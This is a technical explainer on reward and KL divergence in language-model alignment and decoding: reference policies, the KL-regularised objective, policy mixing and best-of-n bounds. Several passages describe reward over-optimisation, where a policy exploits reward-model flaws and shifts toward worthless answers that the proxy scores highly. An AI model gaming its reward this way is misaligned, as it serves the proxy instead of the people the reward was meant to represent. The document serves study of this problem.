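# Reward and KL divergence in decoding: length control, KL thresholds and over-optimisation

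## What is a reference policy, and how is distance from it measured?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. A sampling program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The name for this loop is decoding. The probability of a complete response $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

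$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Researchers use the reinforcement learning term "policy", written $\pi$, for both a language model's distribution over the next token and its distribution over whole responses.

A pre-trained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and many later recipes are variations on it. Contractors wrote example responses, and the team trained the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a finished response and returns a single number. The usual assumption, named after the statisticians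 Bradley and Terry, is that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A response whose reward is 2 points higher therefore has an 88% chance of being preferred. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own.

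Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the SFT model so that its own sampled responses score higher, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or sampling during training. DPO trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the other, both relative to the SFT model's probabilities. In both methods, the SFT model usually serves as the reference policy, a frozen copy that the new model should stay close to, and the trained model is the aligned policy. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, used a DPO-trained version of Llama 3 as the aligned policy and its SFT checkpoint as the reference.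 A developer with both models can generate text from either, or from a combination of the two. The decoding policy is the distribution the tokens actually come from.

### Divergence at a single token

The standard measure of how far a decoding policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the next token $z$ after some text $s$, it is

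$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)=\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}$$

This is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over tokens from the decoding policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the vocabulary held only three possible first words:

| Next token | Decoding policy | Reference policy | Log-ratio | Contribution |
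|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.470 | 0.376 |
| Sorry | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.386 | −0.139 |
| The | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.237 nats. Individual terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

KL divergence is not symmetric. The same table gives 0.320 nats when the reference's probabilities are the weights and the ratio is inverted. The gap between the two directions can be much wider than that. If further training removed "Sorry" altogether and raised "Sure" to 0.90, the divergence from decoding policy to reference would be 0.529 nats, but the divergence from reference to decoding policy would be infinite, because a word with probability 0.40 under the reference would have become impossible. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, a 2026 paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, says that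 the reference-to-policy direction penalises a policy for giving too little probability to text that the reference supports, while the policy-to-reference direction penalises it for generating text that is unlikely under the reference.

Alignment work mostly uses the policy-to-reference direction, and "KL divergence" without further qualification means this direction. It penalises an aligned model only lightly for dropping some of the reference's behaviours, but heavily for adding new ones. For example, a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 adds 0.69 nats on its own. Papers often call this direction the reverse KL and the other the forward KL. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains that these names assume the reference stays fixed while the other distribution changes. At least when the model cannot match the reference exactly,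 forward KL tends to produce policies that cover everything the reference does, while reverse KL tends to produce policies that concentrate on part of it. Values from the two directions are not comparable, and studies that report "the KL" do not all use the same direction.

### Divergence over a whole response

For complete responses the definition is the same, with responses in place of tokens: the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses from the decoding policy. Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the logarithm turns the ratio into a sum. Taking the average position by position gives the chain rule, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, state for language models in general:

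$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The divergence of a response is the expected sum of the per-token divergences along text sampled from the decoding policy, so a difference between the two models is weighted by how often the decoding policy reaches it. Suppose the response in the table has a second token, where the models diverge by 0.1 nats after "Sure", by 0.5 after "Sorry" and not at all after "The". The total is 0.237 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.367 nats. The large divergence after "Sorry" adds only 0.05 nats, because the decoding policy chooses "Sorry" with probability 0.1.

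Longer responses therefore accumulate more divergence. At a steady 0.02 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens accumulates 2 nats and one of 500 tokens accumulates 10, even though both diverge equally from the reference at each token. Reward also tends to rise with length. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) steered a model towards helpful and harmless answers during decoding and found that the answers grew longer as a side effect. Total divergence thus reflects both how far a policy departs from the reference at each token and how many tokens it writes.

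A position adds nothing to the KL divergence if the two models agree there, as they do whenever the decoder samples directly from the reference policy, however unusual the preceding text. If a response begins with a few tokens that are unusual under the reference and then continues by sampling from it, only those first tokens add to the divergence. Any method that switches between two models during decoding depends on this property.

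### Estimating it

Computing the response-level divergence exactly is infeasible for neural language models because it requires summing over every possible response. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw responses from the decoding policy, sum the token log-ratios in each response, and average those sums. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can even be negative, since each draw of "Sorry" in the table contributes −1.386.

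John Schulman popularised an alternative that uses $r-1-\log r$, where $r$ is the reference's probability divided by the decoding policy's. It is never negative and has the same average. For the table, it gives 0.095 for "Sure", 1.614 for "Sorry" and 0 for "The", which again averages to 0.237. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe it as the lower-variance choice, but Amini and colleagues found it far worse than the simple average. They probably differ partly because Shah's team applied the formula token by token, while Amini's applied it to whole responses, where the ratios multiply and a few can become enormous.

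Amini and colleagues proposed a third method, based on the chain rule. It still samples the text, but at each position it computes the per-token divergence exactly, by summing over the whole vocabulary with both models' next-token probabilities, and adds up the results. They tested it on a GPT-2 model tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 sampled responses for each. With one response per estimate, the simple average and the exact per-token method both gave 6.76 nats, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11 respectively. Schulman's formula gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The per-token method needs some extra arithmetic but no extra runs of either model. A divergence of 6.76 nats means that a typical response was roughly 860 times as probable under the tuned model as under the reference.

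If both full distributions are available, the divergence at a single position can be calculated without sampling. Qi and colleagues still estimated the per-token divergence by drawing 1,000 tokens at each position. On the toy table, that estimate would have a standard error of about 0.018 nats, compared with a true value of 0.237. This small error can matter when a rule compares the estimate with a cut-off.

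Shah and colleagues showed that even an accurate estimate of the divergence can yield a biased training signal, and that one common way of adding the KL penalty does not optimise the intended objective. The penalty weight in a training recipe is therefore a poor guide to how far the aligned policy has moved from its reference, so one has to measure that distance.

### Why developers want closeness

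One reason is that the reward model is a fallible proxy for what people want. In the InstructGPT work, Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time. Most of the comparison data consisted of responses from supervised models, so scores for other kinds of text rely on extrapolation. Rafailov and colleagues say that one purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. Without such a constraint, according to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the policy may exploit the reward model's flaws and end up producing nonsensical text that scores highly, which is known as over-optimisation.

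The other reason is that the reference policy already has qualities worth keeping, such as fluent writing, varied answers, and abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. KL divergence is a rougher guide to whether these qualities are kept. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tracked its scores on unrelated benchmarks. The divergence on the new task's prompts, measured from the original model to the tuned one (the opposite of the usual direction), predicted the loss of old abilities fairly well, with an R² of 0.71, against 0.96 in a small image-classification experiment. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, and cases where a larger divergence did not go with more forgetting.

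Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, raise a more fundamental objection. They trained vision-language models on a series of tasks and found that a standard KL penalty slowed learning and failed to prevent forgetting. They attribute this to the penalty covering only the current task's prompts, while the damage occurs on prompts from earlier tasks. Older evidence is consistent with this. InstructGPT got worse on several public benchmarks even though its training included a KL penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the losses by mixing pre-training text back in. Some recent training methods, including DAPO and GSPO, drop the KL term. A low KL is thus decent evidence that behaviour is preserved on the prompts where it was measured, but weak evidence about other prompts. These studies all concern training, which changes the model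 itself. Decoding leaves both models intact, so moving far from the reference policy may worsen the text being generated but causes no permanent loss.

### Reading a reward-KL curve

There is a tradeoff between reward and closeness to the reference policy, so a reward score alone does not show which method is better. Researchers plot a reward-KL curve, with divergence from the reference on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical axis. The reference policy is the point at zero divergence, plotted at its own average reward. Each method has a setting that controls how far it moves from the reference, such as the penalty weight in RLHF, and each value of that setting gives one point on the method's curve. A method whose curve lies above another's gets more reward at the same divergence, or the same reward at a lower divergence. A slightly higher reward at a larger divergence may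 not be an improvement.

Rafailov and colleagues drew such a curve for film-review sentiment. They did 22 training runs with different settings and evaluated each policy every 100 steps. DPO's curve lay above that of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard RLHF algorithm, even when PPO had access to the true reward. They could make that comparison because a sentiment classifier defined the true reward. In most applications no such function exists, and the vertical axis shows a proxy. Qi and colleagues, for example, scored responses with a separately trained reward model. For their dialogue and summarisation tests, Mudgal and colleagues used a larger language model to judge which of two responses was better.

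The horizontal axis also needs checking because it may show a total per response or an average per token, and for some methods it shows an upper bound instead of a measurement. Mudgal and colleagues used such a bound for best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A loose bound places a method too far to the right and makes it look worse than it is. Noise in training can also shift a curve. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the simple KL estimate and 18 with their improved one, using the same objective. The second group supplied 76% of the points on the combined frontier, the set of models that no other model beat on both axes. For each amount of divergence, there is also a highest expected reward that any policy can reach.

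## How much reward can a given divergence buy?

That ceiling follows from the objective that RLHF and DPO share. For a prompt $x$, the objective scores a policy by its expected reward minus a charge for divergence:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the KL-regularised objective. The positive number $\beta$ is the extra reward needed to justify one more nat of divergence. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the best policy moves from the reference for modest gains in reward.

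### The best policy for a given penalty

Rafailov and colleagues derive the solution in a few lines. The KL divergence is itself an average over responses from $\pi$, so both terms fit inside one expectation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

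The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of this new distribution, the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$$

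The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*_\beta$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*_\beta$, the reference distribution reweighted by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. Any other policy's objective is lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*_\beta$.

Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference. Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by $e^{1/\beta}$, and a response with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability. Adding a constant to all the rewards changes nothing. Doubling them has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so values of $\beta$ from work with different reward models are not comparable. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as a Bayesian update,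 with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the reference gives a good answer (reward 1) with probability 0.2 and a bad answer (reward 0) with probability 0.8. At $\beta=1$, the good answer has weight $0.2\times e \approx 0.544$ and the bad one has weight 0.8, so the good answer's new probability is $0.544/1.344 \approx 0.40$. Since the rewards are 1 and 0, this is also the expected reward.

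| $\beta$ | Probability of the good answer | KL from the reference (nats) | Reward gained per nat since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.36 |
| Towards 0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

Giving the good answer with certainty requires a KL divergence of $\ln 5$, about 1.61 nats, because the policy has to raise that answer's probability fivefold, from 0.2 to 1. The required divergence is larger when the good answer is rarer under the reference. If its reference probability were 0.01, the divergence would be 4.6 nats.

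### A penalty and a budget trace the same curve

A developer might prefer to fix a KL budget, say 0.47 nats, and maximise reward within it. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) found that this problem has a unique solution with the same reweighted form, where $\beta$ is set so that the divergence equals the budget.

*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) gives a short argument for why the two problems agree. Take the best policy at some $\beta$ and call its divergence $\varepsilon$. Another policy with more reward and a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ would have a higher $J_\beta$, which is impossible because the first policy maximises $J_\beta$. By the same reasoning, no policy reaches that much reward with less divergence. Each value of $\beta$ therefore gives one point on the best possible reward-KL curve. In the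 example, the curve runs from zero to 1.61 nats, and allowing more divergence than that adds no reward.

A policy within the budget that does almost as well as the optimal policy cannot be very different from it. Yang and colleagues proved that if its expected reward is $\epsilon$ below the optimum, its divergence from the optimal policy is at most $\epsilon/\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, a reward shortfall of 0.01 means a divergence of at most 0.02 nats.

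The divergence budget can apply to each prompt or to the average across prompts. Yang and colleagues set it per prompt, which generally requires a different $\beta$ for each one. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, sets it for the average, so $\beta$ is the same for every prompt and the divergence varies. At $\beta=0.5$, the divergence is 0.47 nats for the prompt in the table and 0.06 nats for a prompt that the reference already answers well 90% of the time.

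### Why returns diminish

$\beta$ is also the slope of the curve, which is the reward gained per additional nat of divergence. As $t=1/\beta$ increases, expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy, and divergence rises at $t$ times that variance. Dividing the first rate by the second gives $1/t=\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, a further 0.01 nats adds about 0.005 of reward. Moving further from the reference means lowering $\beta$, so each additional nat adds less reward than the one before.

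The first small steps are the cheapest. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that the gain near the reference grows with the square root of the divergence. When the score being optimised is also the one being measured, their formula reduces to

$$\text{gain}\approx\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(r)\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

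where the variance is that of the reward among the reference's own responses. For the two-answer example it predicts a gain of 0.19 at 0.11 nats, and the true gain is 0.20. A reference whose responses all score about the same offers little to gain, because reweighting can only exploit differences that already exist.

Mroueh proved a related limit that applies to any policy at any divergence. If the reference's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures their spread. Doubling the maximum gain therefore takes four times the divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 0.47 nats this is 0.49, and the best policy in the example gains 0.45. Earlier experiments with RLHF and best-of-n had found that proxy reward grows with the square root of the divergence.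 Mroueh's result attributes this to the reference's rewards, so a better alignment algorithm could not remove it, though heavier tails would permit faster growth.

### Why the best policy is hard to sample

The formula for $\pi^*_\beta$ assigns probabilities to complete responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. The conversion is exact on paper. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, express it with a "soft value", which for a partial text $s$ (the prompt and the response so far) is

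$$V_\beta(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid s\big]$$

Here the expectation runs over all the ways the reference might finish the text. The best policy then chooses the next token $z$ with probability

$$\pi^*_\beta(z\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\,e^{(V_\beta(s,z)-V_\beta(s))/\beta}$$

One run of the reference model gives its next-token probabilities, but computing the soft values requires the reward of every possible continuation of every candidate token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 tokens left, there are $10^{500}$ continuations. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that drawing even a single token exactly is computationally prohibitive.

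Exact calculation is feasible for much simpler models. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, studied text in which each step depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens and the reward is a sum over neighbouring steps. One backward pass through the text gives the value of every context, and these values determine the exact token probabilities. But the pass needs an entry for every context that affects the future, and for a modern language model the context is the entire text so far. Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, derive the same kind of backward recursion for a different problem, producing output that passes a final check, such as a program's unit tests, under limits on diversity and plausibility. They also have to estimate the values in practice.

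Sampling whole responses avoids the sum. A program can draw a response from the reference and keep it with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The responses it keeps follow $\pi^*_\beta$ exactly. In the example at $\beta=0.25$, it keeps every good answer and 1.8% of the bad ones, and needs between four and five draws for each answer kept. But if nearly all responses score 5 points below the best one, the same $\beta$ requires hundreds of millions of draws. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) approximates $\pi^*_\beta$ by using these acceptance probabilities to weight a modest number of finished responses against one another.

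### The token-level objective is a different problem

Many decoders solve an easier problem at each position. Mudgal and colleagues, whose controlled decoding steers a frozen model with a separate scoring network, define the value of a partial text as the average reward when the reference writes the rest. At each position their objective weighs the expected value of the next token against the divergence of that token's distribution alone. The solution looks familiar:

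$$\pi(z\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\,e^{V_{\text{ref}}(s,z)/\beta},\qquad V_{\text{ref}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\mid s\big]$$

The difference is that a plain average replaces the soft value. The average is computed as if the reference will choose all the later tokens, but the decoder will steer those too. It also leaves out the divergence that later steering will add. Mudgal and colleagues note that their formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level one behind RLHF and DPO.

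*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, for training methods, that a token-level objective has the same optimum as the response-level one if it uses the soft value at every position, so working token by token does not in itself cause the mismatch. The optimum can differ with other token-level targets.

Zhou and colleagues built a small example in which the difference determines the outcome. The decoder first chooses left or right. Left always leads to a reward of 0.1. After going right, the reference gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the average is only 0.05. As $\beta$ shrinks, a decoder guided by averages settles on left and gets 0.1, while the sequence-level optimum goes right, picks the rare branch and gets 1. The soft value of going right is 0.08 at $\beta=1$, still below 0.1, but rises to 0.33 at $\beta=0.25$. The two methods therefore nearly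 agree close to the reference and differ more under stronger optimisation, especially when an opening that can lead to a high reward usually leads to a low one.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude from this example that averages can lead to a larger divergence, but they count only the divergence at the first choice. Over the whole response, picking the rare branch adds $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats, to the optimal policy's divergence. Their claim then holds only if the reference goes left less than one-twentieth as often as it goes right.

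Their experiments are better evidence. They trained a 1-billion-parameter network to predict the rewards that the reference model would reach from each partial text. They then computed soft values from those predictions and used them to steer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on mathematics problems.

| Test and reference model | Reference accuracy | Guided by averages | Guided by soft values |
|---|---|---|---|
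| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% at 6.39 nats | 78.4% at 2.65 nats |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% at 15.27 nats | 27.1% at 7.14 nats |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% at 26.8 nats | 46.7% at 8.69 nats |

The differences in accuracy are small, and the MATH results are based on 500 problems, but the reductions in divergence are large and consistent. The objective may not account for all of the reduction, because Zhou's method also collects training data from the steered model and uses a different loss function.

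### Optimal for the proxy only

These results all concern the reward in the formula, which in practice is a proxy for answer quality. Suppose that with probability 0.19 a reference gives a good answer, which has proxy reward 1, and with probability 0.01 it gives a worthless answer that the reward model wrongly scores 2. All other answers are also worthless and score 0. The optimal policy's probability of a good answer is 0.37 at $\beta=1$ and 0.51 at $\beta=0.5$, but it falls to 0.25 at $\beta=0.25$, where the worthless answer that scores 2 has probability 0.73. The expected proxy reward rises throughout, and at each $\beta$ no other policy with the same divergence has a higher one.

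Choi and colleagues' general condition is that human-rated quality rises along the curve only while quality and proxy reward are positively correlated among the current policy's responses. A good correlation under the reference policy guarantees that quality rises at first, but not that it keeps rising once most responses already score highly. Even over short distances, the curve may overstate the gain from training. In a small DPO experiment that used a second reward model in place of human judgement, Choi and colleagues found about half the gain that ideal reweighting would give at the same divergence.

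## How can the tradeoff be set during decoding?

Sampling exactly from the optimal policy takes too much computation, so practical decoders approximate it. Each has a setting that adjusts the tradeoff between reward and KL divergence without retraining. The choice of method depends on which models the developer has. Mixing requires an aligned policy as well as the reference, best-of-n requires a reward model, and controlled decoding requires a network that can score unfinished text.

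### Mixing the two policies

A developer who dislikes the result of training at one value of $\beta$ would normally have to train again at another. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to imitate the retrained model by combining the aligned policy $\pi_{\text{al}}$ with the reference. For whole responses, the combination is a weighted geometric mean with a mixing coefficient $a$:

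$$\pi_a(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-a}\,\pi_{\text{al}}(y\mid x)^{a}$$

If the aligned policy is the best one at $\beta$, it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Substituting this gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-a}\,\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\big)^{a}=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta/a)}$$

This is the best policy at $\beta/a$. Setting $a=0$ gives the reference and $a=1$ gives the aligned policy. Values in between act like a stronger KL penalty, and values above 1 move further from the reference than the aligned policy does. In the earlier two-answer example, the reference gives the good answer with probability 0.2, and the best policy at $\beta=0.5$ gives it with probability 0.65. Mixing the two gives a probability of 0.40 at $a=0.5$ and 0.93 at $a=2$, the same as the best policies at $\beta=1$ and $\beta=0.25$.

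A trained model is the exact optimum for the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{al}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, a result from the DPO work, but it is never exactly the best policy for its reward model. Whole-response mixing therefore gives the best possible tradeoff between this implicit reward and KL divergence, though the implicit reward may not be quite what the developer wanted.

### Why mixing token by token is approximate

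Liu and colleagues apply the formula to the next-token distributions. The program adds $a$ times the aligned model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, to $1-a$ times the reference's logits, and samples from the result. Whole-response mixing divides every response's weight by the same constant, but token-level mixing divides by a new constant at each position:

$$\hat\pi_a(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1-a}\,\pi_{\text{al}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{a}}{Z_a(x,y_{<t})}$$

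These constants depend on the text so far, so their product differs between responses. When $a$ is between 0 and 1, $Z_a$ is below 1 at positions where the models disagree, and dividing by it gives extra probability to responses that contain such positions.

Suppose a response opens with A or B, each with probability 0.5 under the reference. The reward after A is always 0. After B, it is 2.2 with probability 0.1 under the reference and −2.2 otherwise. The best policy at $\beta=1$ still opens with B half the time, but raises the probability of the 2.2 reward after B to 0.9. Token-level mixing of the reference and this policy at $a=0.5$ also opens with B half the time, because both models give B a probability of 0.5. Mixing is meant to reproduce the best policy at $\beta=2$, but that policy opens with B only 37.5% of the time, because B then has the same average reward as A and adds 0.51 nats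 of divergence after the opening. Token-level mixing and the best policy at $\beta=2$ both have an average reward of 0, but their KL divergences from the reference are 0.26 and 0.22 nats, respectively.

Combining two sets of probabilities token by token can give very different results from combining them over whole completions. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplied GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist is" by its probabilities after "My favorite author is", which should favour people who were both. Across 200 completions, multiplying the probabilities of whole completions gave scores that had a correlation of 0.958 with GPT-2's probabilities after a prompt that asked outright for a physicist and author. Multiplying token by token gave a correlation of only 0.090, because it favoured bland openings that suit either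 prompt, such as "a great guy", over names such as Carl Sagan. An aligned model and its reference usually disagree much less than these two prompts do, so the error from mixing them token by token is probably smaller.

Chan and colleagues reduce the error with sequential Monte Carlo. Their method generates several candidates in parallel, weights each according to how far token-level sampling differs from the whole-response target, and occasionally replaces low-weight candidates with copies of higher-weight ones. The result approaches the exact mixture as the number of candidates grows. They use ten candidates by default, so both models must run on ten texts instead of one.

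### How well mixing imitates retraining

Liu and colleagues compared mixed models with models retrained at the corresponding $\beta$. One test used response length as the reward, since a program can measure it without error. A summary received a reward of 0 if its length was between 40 and 50 and −1 otherwise. At each setting, mixed and retrained models had similar rewards and similar distributions of lengths. The quality of the summaries fell as the length reward rose. A model can maximise this reward without summarising the text, by copying the source and cutting it off at the right length.

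A more realistic test used a model trained to summarise Reddit posts with $\beta=0.1$ and varied $a$ from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to $\beta$ from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. Mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, even when $a$ was above 1. Some models with $a$ above 1 beat the original aligned model, which suggests that its KL penalty was too strong. The comparison matched models by nominal $\beta$ rather than measured KL divergence, so it is better evidence that mixing can help find a good $\beta$ than of how much reward mixing achieves at a given divergence.

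Extrapolating too far degrades the text. When Liu and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at $a=0$, a clear warning at $a=1$ and a garbled warning at $a=10$. In another test, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. It invented content at very low $a$ and did the task properly at $a=2$, but at $a=5$ it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters.

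Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* that the benefit of extrapolating depends on the model. They compared DPO-trained models to mixing at $a=2$, using win rates against a fixed competitor on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for answer length) and Arena-Hard.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, $a=2$ | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, $a=2$ |
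|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |

Both larger models improved on both benchmarks, while the smaller ones got worse on three of the four scores. Zhu and colleagues list identical AlpacaEval results for the two small models, so one result may be a copying error. Setting $a=2$ also moves the policy further from the reference, so the higher scores alone do not show a better tradeoff. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies mixing to diffusion models (systems that generate data by removing noise in steps), reports the most stable results with values between 0 and 1 and warns that larger values may degrade the output.

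### Best-of-n and its divergence bound

Best-of-n needs neither an aligned model nor access to token probabilities. A larger $n$ raises both the reward and the divergence.

For many years researchers calculated that divergence with a formula that follows from ranks. Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference's responses that score no higher than a given response. For a single draw, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the log-ratio to the reference is $\log n+(n-1)\log u$. The average of $\log u$ for the highest draw is $-1/n$, which gives

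$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The argument assumes that the $n$ draws are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. In the two-answer example, best-of-n gives the good answer unless all $n$ draws are bad, so its probability is $1-0.8^n$:

| $n$ | Probability of the good answer | True KL (nats) | Bound (nats) |
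|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 1.44 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 3.17 |

The true divergence cannot exceed 1.61 nats, but the bound keeps growing as more answers are sampled. With only two possible answers, best-of-4 achieves the highest reward possible at its true divergence. A chart that used the bound would place it at 0.64 nats, where the highest possible reward is 0.72, so its reward of 0.59 would appear to be 0.13 below the optimum.

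Beirami and colleagues showed that the bound's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the reference model's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the bound for best-of-100 is off by at most 0.02 nats. The bound is therefore accurate for long, open-ended answers and poor for questions such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model often repeats the same answer. For such cases they proposed an estimator based on the reference model's probability for the selected response, which closely followed the true divergence in their numerical examples.

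Best-of-n often had a better reward-KL curve than reinforcement learning, even though the bound overstates its divergence. Yang and colleagues helped to explain these results by showing that best-of-n approaches the optimal tradeoff under certain limiting conditions. Its divergence from the reference is limited, however, because it grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Best-of-1000 moves at most 5.9 nats from the reference, whereas Amini and colleagues' DPO-tuned GPT-2 model moved 6.76 nats.

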